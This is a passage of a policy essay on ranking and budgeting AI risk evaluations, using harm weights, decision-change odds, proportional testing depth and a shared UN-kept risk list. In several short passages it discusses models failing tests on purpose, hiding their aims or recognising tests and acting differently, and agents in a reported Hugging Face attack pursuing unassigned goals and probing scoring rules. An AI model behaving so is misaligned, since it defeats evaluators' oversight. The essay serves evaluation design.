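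| | 1,000 deaths | $10 billion lost | A million people wrongly refused a job, loan or benefit | A million people no longer able to do important work unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 4% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological misuse | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Fraud | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Discrimination | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Overreliance | 2% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| **First sample's weights** | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
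| **Second sample's weights** | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

The expected harm of a risk area is the sum of each weight multiplied by its probability. For cyberattacks under the first weights, it is 70 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.40 = 6.8.

Expected harm alone would be a poor guide, because an evaluation helps only if somebody acts on the result. If banks will introduce the same checks against AI-assisted fraud whatever a test shows, the test adds little, even if fraud is a serious problem. The institute therefore asks regulators and developers in advance what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. From their answers it estimates the chance that the result changes a decision. It then divides by the cost of a full evaluation in staff-months:

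score = 100 × expected harm × chance of changing a decision / cost

| Risk area | Chance of changing a decision | Cost | Expected harm, first weights | Score and rank | Expected harm, second weights | Score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 50% | 24 | 6.4 | 13.3 (first) | 4.0 | 8.3 (fourth) |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 24 | 6.8 | 11.3 (second) | 5.6 | 9.3 (third) |
| Fraud | 15% | 12 | 6.0 | 7.5 (third) | 6.0 | 7.5 (fifth) |
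| Overreliance | 30% | 24 | 5.4 | 6.8 (fourth) | 10.8 | 13.5 (second) |
| Discrimination | 20% | 12 | 4.0 | 6.7 (fifth) | 10.0 | 16.7 (first) |

Multiplying makes more sense here than in the importance-times-tractability score, because probabilities and staff-months are real quantities. The public's weights are the weakest part. Weights of 70 and 10 have to mean that people consider the first event seven times as bad as the second, so the survey question should use those words. The formula also assumes that a changed decision prevents the same share of the harm in every area. If that is clearly false, the institute should estimate the share for each area separately.

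The institute allocates staff time to whole evaluations in order of score until the 60 staff-months run out. Dividing the time in proportion to the scores could leave every area with only part of a test, although it would look fairer. Under the first weights, biological misuse, cyberattacks and fraud take exactly 60 staff-months. The last place is nearly a tie, with fraud, overreliance and discrimination scoring between 6.7 and 7.5. If the chance that a fraud test changes a decision were 13% instead of 15%, fraud would score lowest of the three. The institute should discuss the choice before letting such a small difference decide it.

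### What changes under the second weights

Under the second sample's weights, discrimination moves from last place to first and overreliance from fourth to second. Biological misuse drops from first to fourth. Fraud falls from third to last because the others have overtaken it, although its score has not changed. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so all these changes come from the weights.

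Cyberattacks receive a full evaluation either way, so the institute can start that evaluation at once. It could spend the remaining 36 staff-months on each sample's first choice, with 24 on biological misuse and 12 on discrimination. The complete budgets, including screening, would be as follows.

| | First weights | Second weights | Each sample's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 28 | 28 | 28 |
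| Biological misuse | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| Fraud | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Discrimination | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Overreliance | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| Reserve | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

The institute can calculate how much each group loses under this compromise. For each full evaluation in a budget, it multiplies the expected harm by the chance that the evaluation changes a decision, then adds up the results. The compromise achieves about 99% of the best possible total under the first sample's weights and 83% under the second's. A budget that followed only the first sample would achieve 69% under the second's weights.

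The dispute over the word "wrongly" also affects the ranking. If the experts use the narrower definition of discrimination and estimate 15% instead of 40%, discrimination's score under the second weights falls from 16.7 to 6.3, and it drops from first place to last. The public sample should therefore choose the definition before the institute spends 12 staff-months on the test.

### The reserve for risks that nobody can test yet

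The eight risks without a test date cannot rank high under this formula. An AI system that hides its aims may be the gravest risk on the list, but without a valid test, no result can change a decision this year, so its score is zero and would stay at zero every year.

A fixed share of the budget avoids this. It also responds to a warning from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Some of the budget therefore has to be spent before then.

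The 20% share is a judgement call, and a larger reserve would mean fewer results this year. The institute should set the share before it calculates any scores, because otherwise every manager with an underfunded test will want to take money from the reserve. Each project should also have to deliver something within a year, such as a method for detecting one kind of deliberate underperformance, or a clear account of why the method failed. After two failures, the money could go to another of the eight.

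### Matching the depth of testing to the risk

A place in the budget does not settle how thorough a test should be. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity, take their answer from the principle of proportionality in EU law. A regulator that requires an evaluation has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Suitability:** the evaluation gives enough information about the risk to be worth having.
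- **Necessity:** no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, staff time and interference with the company's business.
- **Balance:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

They illustrate this with three existing tests of whether an AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It points the model to the code that contains an artificial flaw, so a model that fails probably could not manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but it requires several connected computer systems. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable results, but it appears to be the most expensive. All three can be necessary, because each gives the most information available for the money and effort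 it requires.

A regulator could therefore begin with the test that needs the fewest resources and require the others only if the first result is inconclusive or suggests a higher risk. The invented institute's screening tests work the same way. Suppose its 24 staff-months for biological misuse cover two models at 12 each. If the smaller model clearly fails even the easy tasks, the institute can skip its full evaluation. The 12 staff-months saved would be enough for the fraud evaluation that the compromise left out.

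For the strongest models, screening will save much less. OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, so evaluators would learn almost nothing new from an easy cyber test and should go straight to the hardest one. Evaluators should also interpret failures carefully, because better tools can raise a model's score sharply, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. A model might also fail on purpose. Mougan and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring that the failure be convincing and unambiguous. An institute could also require a second team to try to get a better result from a model before it may skip the full evaluation.

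Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much information an evaluation provides, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the final balance needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They do not propose asking the public to help make that judgment, although the weights a public sample gives to kinds of harm are directly relevant to it. They recommend that researchers publish the burden and effectiveness of their tests, which would also give an institute better cost figures for its budget.

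### Who could keep a shared list

If every evaluator ran this procedure alone, each would pay for its own consultation and write out its own paths to harm. A shared list would save much of that work, and evaluators could still weight the risks differently, as the two samples did.

National institutes have the staff and at least some access to unreleased models, but they depend on governments that can narrow their remit, as the British government did in February 2025. In the United States, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the British institute's counterpart, the main federal evaluator. Khan notes that the proposal defines safety as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and self-improving AI, which leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. The center would also develop its methods together with the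 companies it measures. Khan warns that whoever has the most technical skill can influence a body that keeps updating its own standards, and she sees open public consultation as the protection. Her concern applies equally to a body that sets a list of evaluation priorities.

The EU's AI Office has a scientific panel, legal powers over developers, and a tender that already pays for risk workshops and evaluation tools. But its list has to follow the legal definition of systemic risk, which is why discrimination is no longer one of the mandatory risks. A shared list under EU control would probably have the same limit.

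The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest scope. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven domains, including security, the economy, human rights and democracy, and individual autonomy and child safety. Overreliance and discrimination would fit there more easily than in OpenAI's framework. The panel can also respond to events, and in September it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* describes the brief, which treats the attack as a documented case of AI agents pursuing a goal their developers had not given them. The brief also traces failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response, which makes it close to a written path to harm.

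The panel assesses evidence but does not run evaluations, so it could keep the list but not carry out the evaluations on it. Its independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, but a body that decides which risks come first needs to be able to answer such a charge in detail. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the panel existed, would have excluded experts who currently work for companies or governments or receive substantial consulting fees from them. Even that rule might not cover a researcher with grants from a foundation, one of whose donors invested in an AI company. IARC's practice of publishing interests and checking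 them again at the meeting would at least let outsiders judge such conflicts for themselves.

A new international body is possible but a long way off. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wants comparable assessments, common terminology and more capacity for countries to test AI in their local contexts. A shared list would be a modest start on the first two and would not require a treaty.

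For now, it seems best to divide the work. The UN panel could keep the list of risks, the written paths and the test dates, and accept nominations from anyone. National institutes and the AI Office would apply the weights chosen by their own public, set their own budgets and report what they tested. If a government told its institute to drop a subject, it would stay on the shared list, and everyone could see that nobody was testing for it.

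### How often to reopen it

The parts of the list go out of date at different rates. New models can change test dates and the estimated probability of harm within months. Public weights probably change more slowly, though new experience can make an old ranking obsolete, as may have happened with attachment to chatbots.

Morse and colleagues suggested that the UN panel publish an annual report, with reports from its working groups and updates to them every six months. The same schedule would suit a shared list. Experts would revise the probabilities and test dates every six months. Once a year, the keeper of the list would invite new nominations and compare them with the existing entries, as in the capture-recapture estimate. A new public sample every two years would probably be enough to keep the weights current, provided that smaller surveys were used in between to check for large changes.

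An entry should be reopened immediately after events such as a serious incident, a test becoming too easy for the newest models, or a developer's report that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In the example, if a biological test found no dangerous ability in the strongest models, that result might lower the 8% estimate and free staff-months for another area. The procedure should therefore allow the budget to change during the year in response to results.

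### Whether publication helps developers prepare

When the list is public, developers know what to expect. This is mostly desirable, because a company that learns evaluators will test for discrimination in hiring may make its model fairer before anyone runs the test.

A developer that knows the exact test questions about biological weapons could improve only its test result, by training a model to refuse those questions and little else. The evaluator can detect this by publishing some questions and keeping others of the same kind secret. If a model refuses 95% of the published questions but only 60% of the secret ones, the gap suggests that the developer prepared for the test and left much of the danger in place. The evaluator would have to replace the secret questions regularly, since a developer may see them when it runs the test on its own computers.

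AI systems can prepare as well. A model trained on a detailed description of a test may recognise the test and behave differently. Evaluators should therefore keep test environments and scoring rules secret for longer than the list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn scoring rules.

An evaluator can follow this procedure and still be open about its priorities. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* quotes an earlier recommendation that the process of developing a model for ranking hazardous waste sites "should be as open as possible" to both the people affected and technical experts. An evaluator can publish the risk areas, the public's weights, the range of expert estimates, the formula and the budget without revealing any test questions. For weapons and cyberattacks, it can publish a shortened path to harm and let experts with security clearance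 confirm that the full version is sound.

Publication may also lead developers to neglect whatever is not on the list. To counter this, the institute could spend one of the four staff-months of screening in each area on unannounced tests. It would disclose in advance that it had reserved these five staff-months, and publish the subjects of the tests afterwards.
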